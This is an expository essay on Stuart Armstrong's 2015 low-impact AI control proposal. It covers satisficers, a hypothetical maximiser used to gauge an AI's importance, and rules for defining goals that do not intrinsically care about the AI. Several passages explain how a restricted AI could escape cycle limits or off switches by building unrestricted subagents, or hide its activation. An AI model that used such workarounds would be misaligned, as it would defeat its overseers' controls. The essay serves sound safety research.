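# Goals That Do Not Care About a Particular AI, and Why They Still Conflict With It Over Resources

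## Why a designer would want goals that do not care about one AI

Some AI safety proposals aim to limit how much an AI changes the world, whatever its task. In September 2015, Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggested judging an AI's influence by how much its existence would matter to a second, hypothetical agent with its own goal. If the second agent could ignore the AI without losing anything, the AI has little influence. The test works only if the second agent's goal does not refer to the AI, because an agent whose goal was to destroy the AI would find it important however little the AI did. But the goal must still become harder to achieve when the AI takes things the second agent needs.

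### Utility functions, maximisers and satisficers

"Goal" has a technical meaning in this literature. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and a higher number means that the agent prefers that outcome. Agents seldom know for certain what their acts will lead to, so they compare expected utilities. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all outcomes o, of the utility of o times the probability of o given the act:

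EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking it has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. The entry treats outcomes as what an agent prefers for their own sake, and acts as preferred only for what they bring about. The walker wants to be dry and unburdened, and the umbrella matters only because it affects both. Preferences in this sense don't require feelings, and to say that an AI "cares" about paperclips means that its utility function rises or falls with their number.

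A maximiser always takes the act with the highest expected utility. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) considers AIs whose goals are to make paperclips, to filter the spam from one email account or to cure one person's cancer. A weak AI would probably do these jobs much as its owners intended. A very powerful one could make more paperclips by taking over the resources of the Earth and then of other planets. It could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, and get rid of the cancer by killing the patient. The standard remedy is to add safety conditions to the goal (do not kill anyone, do not imprison anyone), but the list has to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein prefer to keep the goal simple and require a low impact on the world, so that the AI makes a few more paperclips and changes little else.

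Economics seems to offer a ready-made agent of that sort. In 1955 Herbert Simon described a decision-maker who looks for an option above some "aspiration level" rather than the best one. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, recount his example of a person who will sell a house at any price above an acceptable minimum. This is the standard satisficer, an agent that has a utility function u and stops once its utility reaches a threshold t.

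A threshold limits how much utility the agent seeks but not how it gets there. In Armstrong's example, a satisficer needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes a single paperclip. It could simply press the button, but it would also meet the threshold if it sent out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese and then pressed the button. The satisficer might also build a maximiser of its utility function, u. This can be an easy way to reach the threshold, because a maximiser is at least as good at raising u as a satisficer is.

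Armstrong therefore used "satisficer" in a second, informal sense. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, a post of March 2015, it meant an agent that tries to achieve a goal "without making huge changes on the universe". Readers who preferred the standard notation could think of this as a threshold that depends on the facts, such as how easy u is to increase. Simon's thresholds also change. His house seller, for example, asks for more after several tempting offers that fall just short. But those changes help the seller settle on a price, and they don't limit how the sale affects anyone else.

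Some readers of the post disliked the name because Armstrong's agent has no visible threshold. One of them proposed that a well-behaved satisficer should search its options in rising order of effort and harm to others. To get the light in a room right, it would consider adjusting the curtains early, blocking the sun with a satellite much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never get that far. But this ordering requires a measure of harm, which the designer doesn't have.

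### Finding an agent by its importance

A low-impact goal needs a baseline to measure impact against. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI is turned on with the world in which it never is. They write X for the event that turns it on and ¬X for that event not happening. To make ¬X a real possibility, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. The two worlds will always differ physically, because even the smallest act moves particles and the differences compound. Some differences don't matter, such as the atoms of the US president ending up slightly to the left of where they would have been. Designers want to rule out the important differences, which requires a definition of "important".

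An AI under a restriction can create or recruit a subagent, a second agent that carries out the AI's aims without the restriction. Armstrong discussed this in *The subagent problem is really hard*. If the designer limits an AI to a certain number of computer cycles, the AI can use them to build a subagent with the same aim and no limit. Off switches have the same weakness, since turning off the original AI achieves little once its subagents are at work.

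The designer could respond by forbidding subagents, but would then have to define the term, which Armstrong thought almost impossible. A corporation might qualify, or a seduced employee. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be an artwork or a slow computer. His best candidate for a definition was an intelligence that plans and reacts to events, but he saw that the AI would then build helpers that do not "react" in whatever way the definition specifies.

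Later work has not removed the difficulty. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had other effects on the world. From this they derive a procedure for finding agents in data, given a set of variables. Their formal definition resembles Armstrong's "reactive" one, and his worry about helpers designed to evade it seems to apply here too. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that the result depends on the choice of variables. With one reasonable choice the procedure finds an agent, and with another it finds none. They argue that goals also depend on the observer's choices. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has a goal if the observer lets "set the room to 20 degrees" count as one. Their argument is philosophical, with no formal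 proof, but it is consistent with the trouble Armstrong ran into. According to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), outward behaviour is not much help either, because it can mislead observers about the mechanism inside.

Armstrong got around this by no longer trying to detect agents in general. A weak or well-hidden agent may be impossible to pick out, but a powerful one matters to anyone else who wants to shape the future. In *Detecting agents and subagents* (March 2015), he imagined a slice of space-time around the moment a superintelligent AI is turned on. Knowing about the AI would obviously help predict what happens next more than knowing about anything else in the slice. He then defined the agent as whatever part of the slice is most valuable to know about, or would be most valuable to change. This definition might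 pick out something that isn't an agent, such as a large asteroid heading for Earth, but that mistake is tolerable because anything it picks out must be very important. A reader commented that Armstrong had really defined powerful things, which is hardly a problem if the aim is to limit influence.

In that post, Armstrong took "valuable" to mean valuable to a hypothetical agent that only gathers resources, since almost any other agent uses some of them up. The next day, in *Defining a limited satisficer*, he extended the test to many agents with other goals, real or hypothetical. These agents should judge that a proper satisficer's existence has little effect on the future and on how well their own goals are met. They should also see little to gain from trading with it or rewriting it to serve their goals.

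### The 2015 proposal

The September proposal involves an expansionist agent, E, and a hidden agent, H. E spreads outwards and fills all the space it can reach with whatever it makes, probably including factories and tracking devices. H is somewhere inside that space. Eventually E detects H and plans how to deal with it, or E finds that H is hampering its plans, or H hides so well that E's plans proceed as if H were not there. H is important to E in the first two cases and has no influence that E can trace in the third. Armstrong concluded that if E finds H unimportant, then H is almost certainly unimportant.

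The designer only needs a description of E that is good enough to estimate what E would find. E can stay hypothetical, and actually running it would be reckless because it is the kind of AI that designers fear. Armstrong thought such a description feasible, since people who can build dangerous AIs can presumably also produce examples of them, even if they cannot define "agent". People who doubt the wider case for AI risk may still accept that somebody could build a universe-filling machine if they tried.

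The third case may be misleading, because an H that hides only when E is present would look harmless in the test, and E is absent in the real world. Armstrong therefore added a requirement that the AI should matter about equally whether or not the hypothetical agent exists. The test's result also depends on E's goal, so it may miss damage to things E has no use for. For this reason, the general version of the proposal repeats the test with many different goals. It replaces H with the AI that the designer wants to limit, and E with a maximiser whose goal can vary.

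| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S(u) | The monitored AI, a satisficer in the informal sense, with its own goal u |
| X | The event that turns S(u) on; ¬X means that it does not happen |
| M(v) | The hypothetical maximiser, which pursues a goal v without restraint |
| Y(v) | The event that turns M(v) on |
| V | The class of goals v that are fit for the test |

Armstrong set the probability of X close to 1, because the designers intend to use their AI, and the probability of Y(v) close to 0, because nobody intends to build M(v). He also placed the two events outside each other's light cones, so no signal could travel between them, even at the speed of light. Starting either agent therefore cannot affect whether the other starts.

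Armstrong listed the scheme's assumptions, and the sixth, A.6, is that a designer can define a class V of utility functions that place no intrinsic value on the presence or absence of S(u) or X. The test fails without this assumption, because some goals make X important by construction. Armstrong's example was a goal that rewards staples if X happens and paperclips if it does not. An M(v) with this goal cannot decide what to manufacture until it knows whether S(u) exists. X would be vital to it even if S(u) did nothing, and no improvement to the design of S(u) could change that. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the same kind of goal in a footnote to their version of the test.

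Complete indifference would also make the test useless, because if M(v) scored the same whatever S(u) did, every AI would pass, even one that had consumed the solar system. Armstrong immediately added that goals in V should certainly care if S(u) eats all their resources.

A small example shows how a goal can meet both demands. M(v) has 100 units of material and makes one paperclip from each, and v is the number of paperclips. If S(u) does not exist, M(v) makes 100 paperclips. If S(u) exists, it uses 30 of the units, which leaves enough for 70 paperclips. Nothing in v refers to S(u), so a world with 70 paperclips scores 70 whether S(u) took the missing material or a flood washed it away. M(v) still loses 30 paperclips because S(u) exists, but the size of that loss depends on how much material S(u) uses. If the designers rebuild S(u) so that it needs only one unit, the loss drops to one paperclip,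 and if it needs nothing, to zero.

Under the staples-or-paperclips goal, the existence of S(u) can change M(v)'s score by as much as 100 points, even if S(u) uses no material. Suppose M(v) can make 100 of either product and scores one point for each item of the right kind. It scores 100 if it knows whether X happened, but 0 if it guesses wrongly and commits all its material.

One well-chosen goal is not enough, however. An AI that used little metal could pass the paperclip test while draining every river on the planet. Armstrong wanted V to be as broad as possible, and certainly too large for anything in the universe to go through element by element. The designer therefore can't list the approved goals by hand and needs a general rule for which goals belong in V.

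Armstrong did not supply one, and he called the whole proposal underdeveloped. It belongs to a series of ideas for controlling AI that he began on a two-day solitary retreat early in 2015, with sponsorship from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his index to the series, *New(ish) AI control ideas*, he later noted "big doubts" about two of the original sixteen ideas, including a recipe for building a satisficer. The index gives the common thread of the series as "if you want something, you have to define it, then code it". By that standard A.6 is unfinished, because Armstrong assumed that V could be defined, referred readers to earlier ideas for ways to define it, and gave one example of a goal that V has to leave out.

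## What it means not to care about an agent intrinsically

Assumption A.6 depends on the word "intrinsically". Most readers will roughly understand what Armstrong meant, but a general rule for V has to give a yes or no answer for every goal v.

### Wanting a thing for its own sake

Philosophers distinguish valuing a thing as a means, as a walker values an umbrella, from valuing it for its own sake, as most parents value their children's health. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore proposed testing whether a thing has value of its own by imagining that it existed entirely alone and judging whether its existence would be good.

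Christine Korsgaard argued in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983) that the usual contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value confuses two distinctions. The first is whether a thing gets its value from its own nature (intrinsic) or from its relation to something else (extrinsic). The second is whether people value it as an end (final) or as a means (instrumental). Shelly Kagan's *Rethinking Intrinsic Value* (1998) gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. A museum may treasure the pen for its own sake, not for writing, but only because of its history.

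In Korsgaard's terms, A.6 concerns final value. Suppose a goal rewards M(v) for keeping S(u) in existence because S(u) was the first machine of its kind. The reason lies in S(u)'s history, as with the pen, but M(v) would want S(u) to exist even if M(v) had no use for it. X would matter to this goal however little S(u) did, so V has to exclude the goal. For the same reason, V has to exclude a goal that rewards M(v) for destroying S(u).

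There are at least four ways to turn this into a rule, but Armstrong did not state any of them as the definition of V. The comparison of expected values is his, but he used it to measure how important X is to a goal. The other three are reconstructions of what he may have meant.

| Rule | A goal v belongs in V if ... | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | the written goal does not mention X | Reconstruction from Armstrong's staples-or-paperclips example |
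| Matched histories | v gives the same value to any two histories that differ only in X | Reconstruction of "intrinsically" |
| Equal expectations | the expected value of v is the same with X as with ¬X | Armstrong's measure of importance, turned into an entry rule |
| No direct arrow | no arrow runs straight from X to v in a causal diagram, though X may affect v through other variables | Reconstruction with tools from causal modelling |

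Any acceptable rule should include the plain paperclip goal and exclude the goal that rewards staples if X happens and paperclips otherwise.

### The wording of the goal

The wording rule gets both of these right, and a designer could apply it with a text search. But a utility function is an assignment of numbers to outcomes, and different sentences can describe the same function. "Count paperclips if X happens, and count paperclips if X does not happen" mentions X twice, but it assigns exactly the same numbers as "count paperclips". The rule excludes the first description and admits the second, even though they describe the same function.

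It also allows goals that it should exclude. When Armstrong and Levinstein choose variables for measuring an AI's impact, they leave out those too closely connected to X, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. A goal could reward staples while the meter on S(u)'s power line is running and paperclips while it is stopped. The wording of this goal does not mention X, yet M(v) would behave almost exactly as it would under the staples-or-paperclips goal. A workable rule therefore has to depend on the numbers a goal assigns, regardless of how the goal is worded.

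### Equal expected values

Write E(v|X) for the expected value of v given that X happens, and E(v|¬X) for its expected value given that X does not. Armstrong suggested the gap between the two as a rough gauge of how much X matters to v. Armstrong and Levinstein build one version of their impact penalty from the same gap, taking the largest they can find over many goals and many sets of background facts. If "indifferent" meant exactly what it says, V would contain the goals for which the gap is zero:

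E(v|X) = E(v|¬X)

This fails as an entry rule in both basic cases. M(v) again has 100 units of material, each of which makes one paperclip or one staple.

| Goal | Material S(u) uses | E(v\|X) | E(v\|¬X) | Verdict of the rule | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 30 | 70 | 100 | Exclude | Admit |
| Paperclips | 0 | 100 | 100 | Admit | Admit |
| Staples if X, paperclips if ¬X; M(v) learns about X in time | 0 | 100 | 100 | Admit | Exclude |
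| Staples if X, paperclips if ¬X; M(v) never learns, and makes staples | 0 | 100 | 0 | Exclude | Exclude |

The error in the first row is the more damaging one. The paperclip goal is the standard example of a goal that does not care about S(u) intrinsically, yet the rule excludes it because S(u) uses 30 units. If the designers rebuilt S(u) to use nothing, the rule would include the same goal, so the membership of V would depend on which AI is being tested. Worse, the rule excludes exactly those goals that S(u) harms or helps, which leaves the test with nothing to detect.

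The rule admits the staples-or-paperclips goal because M(v) can adapt. It finds out whether X happened, makes 100 of whichever product counts, and scores 100 in both cases, even though the goal still depends crucially on X. In the last row, M(v) doesn't know whether X happened. It makes staples because X is very probable, and the rule now excludes the goal. The last two rows have the same goal and differ only in what M(v) knows.

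Armstrong and Levinstein also point out in a footnote that a designer may want only X's causal consequences, which conditional probability does not separate from X's value as evidence. Suppose hot weather makes the unstable gas more likely to interrupt the start signal and also slows M(v)'s factories. Then ¬X is evidence of hot weather, so E(v|¬X) is lower than E(v|X) even if S(u) never does anything. They used conditional probability for simplicity.

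### Histories that differ only in X

The matched-histories rule compares complete histories of the world rather than expectations. If two histories h and h′ are alike except that X happens in h and not in h′, then v(h) must equal v(h′). The rule resembles Moore's test, except that it holds the rest of the world fixed instead of removing it.

The rule handles the basic cases well. Under the paperclip goal, a history with 70 paperclips and X scores 70, as does its twin with 70 paperclips and ¬X, so the rule allows the goal. M(v) would have made 100 paperclips if X had not happened, but that history is not the twin. Under the staples-or-paperclips goal, a history with 100 staples and X scores 100 and its twin scores 0, so the rule excludes the goal. Neither verdict depends on what M(v) knows or how much material S(u) uses.

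But physically, a world with X and a world with ¬X never have all their particles in the same places. If no two possible histories differ only in X, there are no pairs to compare, so every goal trivially satisfies the rule, including the staples-or-paperclips goal.

One reply is that v is a mathematical function, so its designer can define it for impossible histories too. But M(v) will never have to choose between impossible histories, so the numbers v assigns to them don't affect what it does. Two goals could agree about every possible history and produce the same behaviour in every situation, even though only one of them satisfied the rule.

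A better repair is to describe histories in less detail, which Armstrong and Levinstein do for their own purpose and call coarse-graining. They list many variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat two worlds as equivalent if they match on every variable. A fully detailed world either contains the active AI or doesn't, so it has zero probability under one of X and ¬X, but a group of equivalent worlds can have positive probability under both. Twins are then two worlds in the same group, one with X and one without, even if they differ at the atomic level.

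The repaired rule works only if the list covers nearly everything except the traces of S(u). If the list leaves out rivers, a goal that rewards clean rivers gives different values to worlds in the same group, so the rule excludes it even though it has nothing to do with S(u). If the list includes the meter on S(u)'s power line, the rule wrongly allows the goal that depends on the meter's reading. Armstrong and Levinstein would leave out the AI's own electricity consumption but include the whole county's, provided the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise.

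### Causal diagrams, and direct and total effects

The no-direct-arrow rule comes from diagrams of what influences what. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) starts from an ordinary causal graph, in which arrows connect variables and never form a loop. For example, a burglar or a small earthquake can trigger an alarm, and the alarm can lead the security company to call. If somebody intervenes to change one variable, the change can spread along the arrows but not against them. Setting off the alarm by hand may cause a call, but it doesn't bring a burglar.

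A causal influence diagram adds two kinds of variable to the graph. Decision nodes represent an agent's choices, and utility nodes represent what the agent tries to maximise. All other nodes are chance nodes. In one of the 2019 paper's examples, a program recommends a daily calorie intake (the decision) to improve a user's fitness (the utility). The best intake depends on how active the user is, which the program can't observe, so it relies on a step count. An arrow from the step count to the decision shows that the program has this information when it chooses.

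*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the diagrams more exactly. Each variable other than a decision has a function that computes its value from a random term and the variables with arrows into it. A decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. This also solves the hot-weather problem, because a designer who sets X by intervention breaks its link with the weather.

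For the paperclip goal, the route from X to v looks like this:

X → material that S(u) takes → number of paperclips → v

For the paperclip goal, only the number of paperclips has an arrow into v. For the staples-or-paperclips goal, the number of staples, the number of paperclips, and X all have arrows into v. X has one because computing the score requires knowing whether X happened. The rule forbids this arrow from X to v.

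The total effect of X on v is the change in v when we switch X and let everything else respond. The direct effect is the change in v when we switch X and hold all the other variables fixed. For the paperclip goal, the total effect is 70 − 100 = −30. If we hold the number of paperclips at 100 and switch from ¬X to X, the score stays at 100, so the direct effect is zero and the whole loss comes from X's effect on the material.

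Suppose the goal is staples-or-paperclips, S(u) uses nothing, and M(v) learns about X in time to respond. Under ¬X, M(v) makes 100 paperclips and scores 100. If X held instead and the output stayed the same, the score would fall to 0, so the direct effect of X is −100. But M(v) responds to X by making 100 staples, which brings the score back to 100. The total effect is zero only because this response cancels a very large direct effect. Equal expectations are therefore the wrong test for which goals qualify, because they reflect total effects, while intrinsic concern depends on direct effects.

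One comparison isn't enough to show that an arrow is absent. If M(v) has made 50 staples and 50 paperclips, switching X leaves the score of the staples-or-paperclips goal at 50. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues therefore draw an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first changes the second for at least one setting of the remaining variables. V should contain only goals whose scores stay the same when X is switched, at every setting of the other variables.

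Given the same list of variables, this rule and the repaired matched-histories rule are nearly equivalent. Both require v to stay the same when X changes and nothing else on the list does. With the diagram, the designer can set the variables in a model instead of having to find two natural histories that match.

### "Direct" depends on what is in the diagram

Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a diagram of the paperclip case contains only X and v, the loss of 30 paperclips can only be represented by an arrow from X to v, so the rule excludes the paperclip goal.

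Kenton and colleagues show the same dependence with a thermometer. Their three variables are the designer's blueprint, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three, their method labels the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as the thing valued. If the modeller leaves out the readings, the method labels the thermometer itself as the thing valued. They do not regard this as a mistake, since people speak both ways. But a designer of V must therefore settle on the variables before looking for arrows.

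Their advice on choosing variables carries over to V. It should be clear how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. The variables should also be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. For example, "X happens" and "the number of times X happens" could not both be variables, because nobody can make the first true while holding the second at zero.

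A diagram can also leave out a real connection. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and might change users' opinions to get more clicks. They propose rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user, which must predict what the original user would click. Their diagram shows no route from the users' changed opinions to the reward. Kenton and colleagues reply that engineers usually train such models on past behaviour, which may already reflect changed opinions, and in that case the missing connection exists. Similarly, if a designer learned v from data instead of writing it as a formula, the training data could make v depend on X even if the diagram showed no connection between them.

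### The AI's hardware, and people who like the AI

Suppose that v counts every paperclip in the world, and that a technician has used ten paperclips to tidy the cables inside S(u)'s cabinet. Part of S(u) now has positive value under v. Both the matched-histories rule and the no-direct-arrow rule still admit v, which seems right, because the ten paperclips count for no more in the cabinet than they would in a drawer, and M(v) would accept the dismantling of S(u) if the clips survived. It also helps that X is the event of switching S(u) on, not building it, so the same ten clips are in the cabinet under ¬X.

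The case is harder if v counts something found only in S(u), such as an alloy that engineers developed for its processor and that wears away as it runs. Formally, v is still a goal about an amount of metal, and X affects that amount only through the wear. In practice, v depends on one machine, so it contains a disguised reference to the AI. Neither rule catches this unless the designer notices that only S(u) contains the alloy.

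A different difficulty arises when people care about the AI. Let v be the happiness of the engineers who built S(u), which is 60 if the machine stays off and 65 if it starts, simply because they are pleased to see it running. X affects v through what the engineers see and how they feel, and if their happiness stays at 60, switching X changes nothing. Both rules admit the goal, because under it the AI is a means of cheering people up, and a good party might work equally well. Yet X is worth five points to M(v) even when S(u) does nothing, so the importance test would reflect the AI's popularity as well as its actions.

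As a partial remedy, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest putting the AI in a sealed box, more to hide whether it is on than to stop it acting. Any visible difference between X and ¬X then comes from the AI's decisions and not from its mere existence. In the diagram, the box cuts the arrow from X to what the engineers see.

The box doesn't help with another version of the case. Some philosophers hold that a person's life goes better when her desires come true, even if she never finds out. Suppose v counts fulfilled desires, and one engineer wants S(u) to run. A modeller could draw arrows from X to "fulfilled desires" and from there to v, with no direct arrow from X to v. But the fulfilment of this desire isn't logically independent of X, since nobody can hold it at "fulfilled" while S(u) stays off. If the modeller replaces "fulfilled desires" with independent variables, such as what each person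 wants, v needs X as a direct input, so the rule excludes the goal.

Whether concern for people is compatible with A.6 therefore depends partly on what makes their lives go well. This matters for the proposal because Armstrong and Levinstein want the set of goals in their importance test to contain more or less everything that humans may really care about. If some humans care about the AI itself, the set cannot include that concern and also exclude every goal that cares directly about X.

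### Pointing to the AI by the moment it starts

All four rules are stated in terms of X rather than S(u), because a rule against caring about "the agent S(u)" would need a way to tell, at every later time, which parts of the world belong to S(u). Armstrong explains why this is difficult in *Detecting agents and subagents*. Agents don't always come as a neat package of sensors, actuators and a utility function. Somebody could hide one in the natural movements of the solar system or in internet traffic, and an investigator would have trouble even saying what to look for.

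Defining X requires specifying only a wire and a moment. The engineers know where the wire is and can say what it means for the signal to get through. Everything that S(u) later does or builds is a consequence of that signal, including subagents that nobody would recognise as such. Armstrong also thought that an AI with a large effect on the world would have difficulty hiding when it was created, was turned on, or escaped.

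But the event X is distinct from the machine it starts. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the signal fails, the operators will probably question their estimate of the odds and try again. A history with ¬X would then also contain S(u), only a little later, so comparing it with a history with X shows almost nothing. They refer to other methods that might deal with this but don't work out the details.

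A goal can also concern the AI without depending directly on X. Suppose v rewards M(v) if S(u) has been destroyed an hour after it starts. If a variable represents the state of S(u) at that hour, X has no direct arrow to v, so the rule allows this goal. A.6 forbids it because A.6 also refers to S(u). To follow A.6 in full, the designer would have to forbid direct arrows from every variable that describes S(u) itself, which again requires knowing what S(u) consists of.

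### What a causal definition of an agent would add

Kenton and colleagues partly answer this by defining agents by how they adapt. In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, the chance is 0.3. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, and the mouse knew this, it would head left. By contrast, a rock blocking a pipe would not change size if somebody widened the pipe, so the rock is not an agent.

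The method can also distinguish what the mouse wants from what it only uses to get it. Suppose the model is changed so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that knows this no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Its response to the cheese doesn't depend on any later consequence in the model. Kenton and colleagues mark responses of this second kind with "terminal edges", which identify the variables an agent cares about for their own sake.

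This would be useful if a designer had an M(v) but could not read its goal. The designer would leave v out of the model, block every effect of X on material and other resources, then change the probability of X and tell M(v) the new value. An M(v) with the paperclip goal would not change its behavior. One with the staples-or-paperclips goal would switch to making paperclips once X became unlikely, even though X no longer affected anything else in the model. The designer would have to do this in thought or in a small simulation, since a real M(v) is too dangerous to run. The theorem that guarantees correct labels would also not apply, because it assumes that agents can influence whatever they value, and M(v) cannot influence X.

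The definition is less promising as a way of finding S(u) itself. Many AI systems learn a policy in training and keep it fixed afterwards. Such a policy would not adapt if its actions began to have different effects, so by this definition the agent is usually the training process that produced the policy, not the policy itself. If S(u) worked this way, the start signal would still lead to S(u), but a search for the agent would lead to the training process, which had finished before X happened.

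Under this definition, the procedure merges two agents into one when they share a single utility. Kenton and colleagues found that this happened with a human and a robot assistant who had the same goal, and they treat it as an error for later work to correct. The merger might suit Armstrong's purposes, because a subagent that S(u) built to pursue u would count as part of S(u). However, S(u) could probably avoid the merger by giving the subagent a slightly different goal.

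## Goals that refer to the AI in disguise

The meter on S(u)'s power line let a goal depend on X without mentioning it. An engineer could build a more reliable stand-in by wiring a lamp to the start signal, so that it lights if X happens and stays dark otherwise. In a causal diagram, a goal that rewards staples when the lamp is lit and paperclips when it is dark looks harmless:

X → lamp → v

The diagram for the plain paperclip goal had the same shape, so the no-direct-arrow rule allows both goals. If the designer banned the lamp from the list of variables that goals may use, the warmth of the room, the noise of the fans or any newspaper that reports the launch would serve almost as well.

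### Grue, bleen and staplips

A single word can also disguise a reference. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour words "grue" and "bleen" for a puzzle about induction. In the version in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), grue means green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards, and bleen means the reverse. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims predict different colours for emeralds from 2030 onwards.

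Whether grue or green looks like a patchwork of two colours and a date depends on which colour words we start with. People who had only the words grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards", so they could dismiss green for the same reason we might dismiss grue.

The same trick works on the staples-or-paperclips goal. Let a "staplip" be a staple if X happens and a paperclip if it does not, and let a "clipple" be the reverse. The goal is now "maximise staplips", which is as short as "maximise paperclips". In the new vocabulary, the innocent goal is the clumsy one: "maximise clipples if X happens, and staplips if it does not". The no-direct-arrow rule changes its verdicts along with the vocabulary:

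| Goal | Diagram with X, staples and paperclips | Diagram with X, staplips and clipples |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise paperclips | No arrow from X to v, so admit | Arrow from X to v, so exclude |
| Maximise staplips | Arrow from X to v, so exclude | No arrow from X to v, so admit |

Logical independence doesn't favour either list, since any number of staplips can go with any number of clipples whether or not X happens.

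Armstrong and Levinstein ran into this problem when working on low impact. They wanted an AI to form general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", while assuming that a second AI was off, and then to apply those concepts with the second AI on. They wanted to rule out concepts that artificially combined the two cases but, citing Goodman, found no easy way to tell these from natural ones.

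### Natural in one universe and not in another

Many philosophers follow David Lewis, who argued in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, they consider this an objective matter, and Lewis called the unnatural properties "gerrymandered". On this view, green is more natural than grue whatever language people speak. Armstrong concluded in 2015 that naturalness depends on the universe the speakers live in.

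He imagined a planet with one large blue sun, which rises and sets, and several small green suns, which never set. Emeralds there always look green and sapphires always look blue. Diamonds look green when only the green suns are up, and blue once the blue sun rises. The inhabitants need a word for things that behave like diamonds, and "grue" is a useful one. On a second planet, with a large green sun and small blue ones, people find "bleen" natural instead. Both words pick out roughly what people on Earth call white.

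Physics also has patchwork quantities, such as energy, which adds together terms for an object's height, speed, temperature, composition and mass. This sum would sound ridiculous if a philosopher proposed it without knowing any physics, but it is useful in this universe, while a similar sum with the wrong power of the height would be useless.

Armstrong traced the difference to the evidence people expect to get. On Earth, people can learn an object's colour in a lit basement without learning the time, or learn the time from a clock without seeing the object. They would need very contrived circumstances to become confident that an object is currently grue without knowing its colour or the time. On the planet with the blue sun this is easy, because a hardness test identifies a diamond at any hour.

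### Naturalness relative to X

To turn this into a formula, Armstrong narrowed the question to whether a category is natural relative to X, which is all that V requires. A goal that rewards staples in summer and paperclips in winter is odd, but V can allow it as long as the seasons are unrelated to S(u). V can also allow sensible goals that vary with circumstances, such as heating a house in winter and cooling it in summer.

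Armstrong built the measure for a neighbouring problem, in which an AI behaves well if X happens and the designer wants the good behaviour to carry over to ¬X. In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, he has the AI define its values through yes-or-no variables, each called Z, that do not have X in their definitions. "Nuclear war" qualifies. "Nuclear war XOR X", which is true when exactly one of the two happens, does not. The measure uses the odds of Z, which are the probability of Z divided by the probability of ¬Z. The AI should choose variables that minimise this quantity:

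Variance of log [ odds(Z given X and E) / odds(Z given ¬X and E) ]

E is the evidence somebody expects to find, and the variance is taken over all possible values of E. Evidence about X alone or Z alone doesn't change the fraction. Only evidence that connects X and Z changes it, so a perfectly natural category has a variance of zero.

Suppose a drawer holds one item, equally likely to be a staple or a paperclip, and X has an even chance of happening, independently of the item. (In Armstrong's proposal X is almost certain, but even odds keep the arithmetic short.) The designers expect one of four equally likely findings:

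| Finding | P(staple) | P(X) | Log for "staple" | Log for "staplip" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blurred photograph suggests a staple | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.77 |
| A blurred photograph suggests a paperclip | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | −2.77 |
| A faulty meter suggests that S(u) is on | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| A faulty meter suggests that S(u) is off | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | | | 0 | 3.84 |

In the first row, a staple has probability 0.4 with X and 0.4 with ¬X, and a paperclip has 0.1 with each. For "staple", the fraction is (0.4 / 0.1) / (0.4 / 0.1) = 1, and its natural logarithm is 0. A staplip is a staple under X (0.4) but a paperclip under ¬X (0.1), so its fraction is (0.4 / 0.1) / (0.1 / 0.4) = 16, and the logarithm is 2.77. Staples therefore score better than staplips, as they should.

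But this result depends on the photographs. If the designers replace them with a machine that detects staplips directly and is right four times in five, the last two columns of the table swap: "staplip" now has a variance of 0 and "staple" has 3.84. Armstrong anticipated this, warning that a demented human or a powerful AI could put everything in boxes, smash the clocks and set up detectors for strange categories. In the asteroid post he therefore took E from an imaginary random sampling of space at the moment the AIs start, because the AIs cannot physically affect it. This prevents tampering, but somebody still has to decide what the sampling records.

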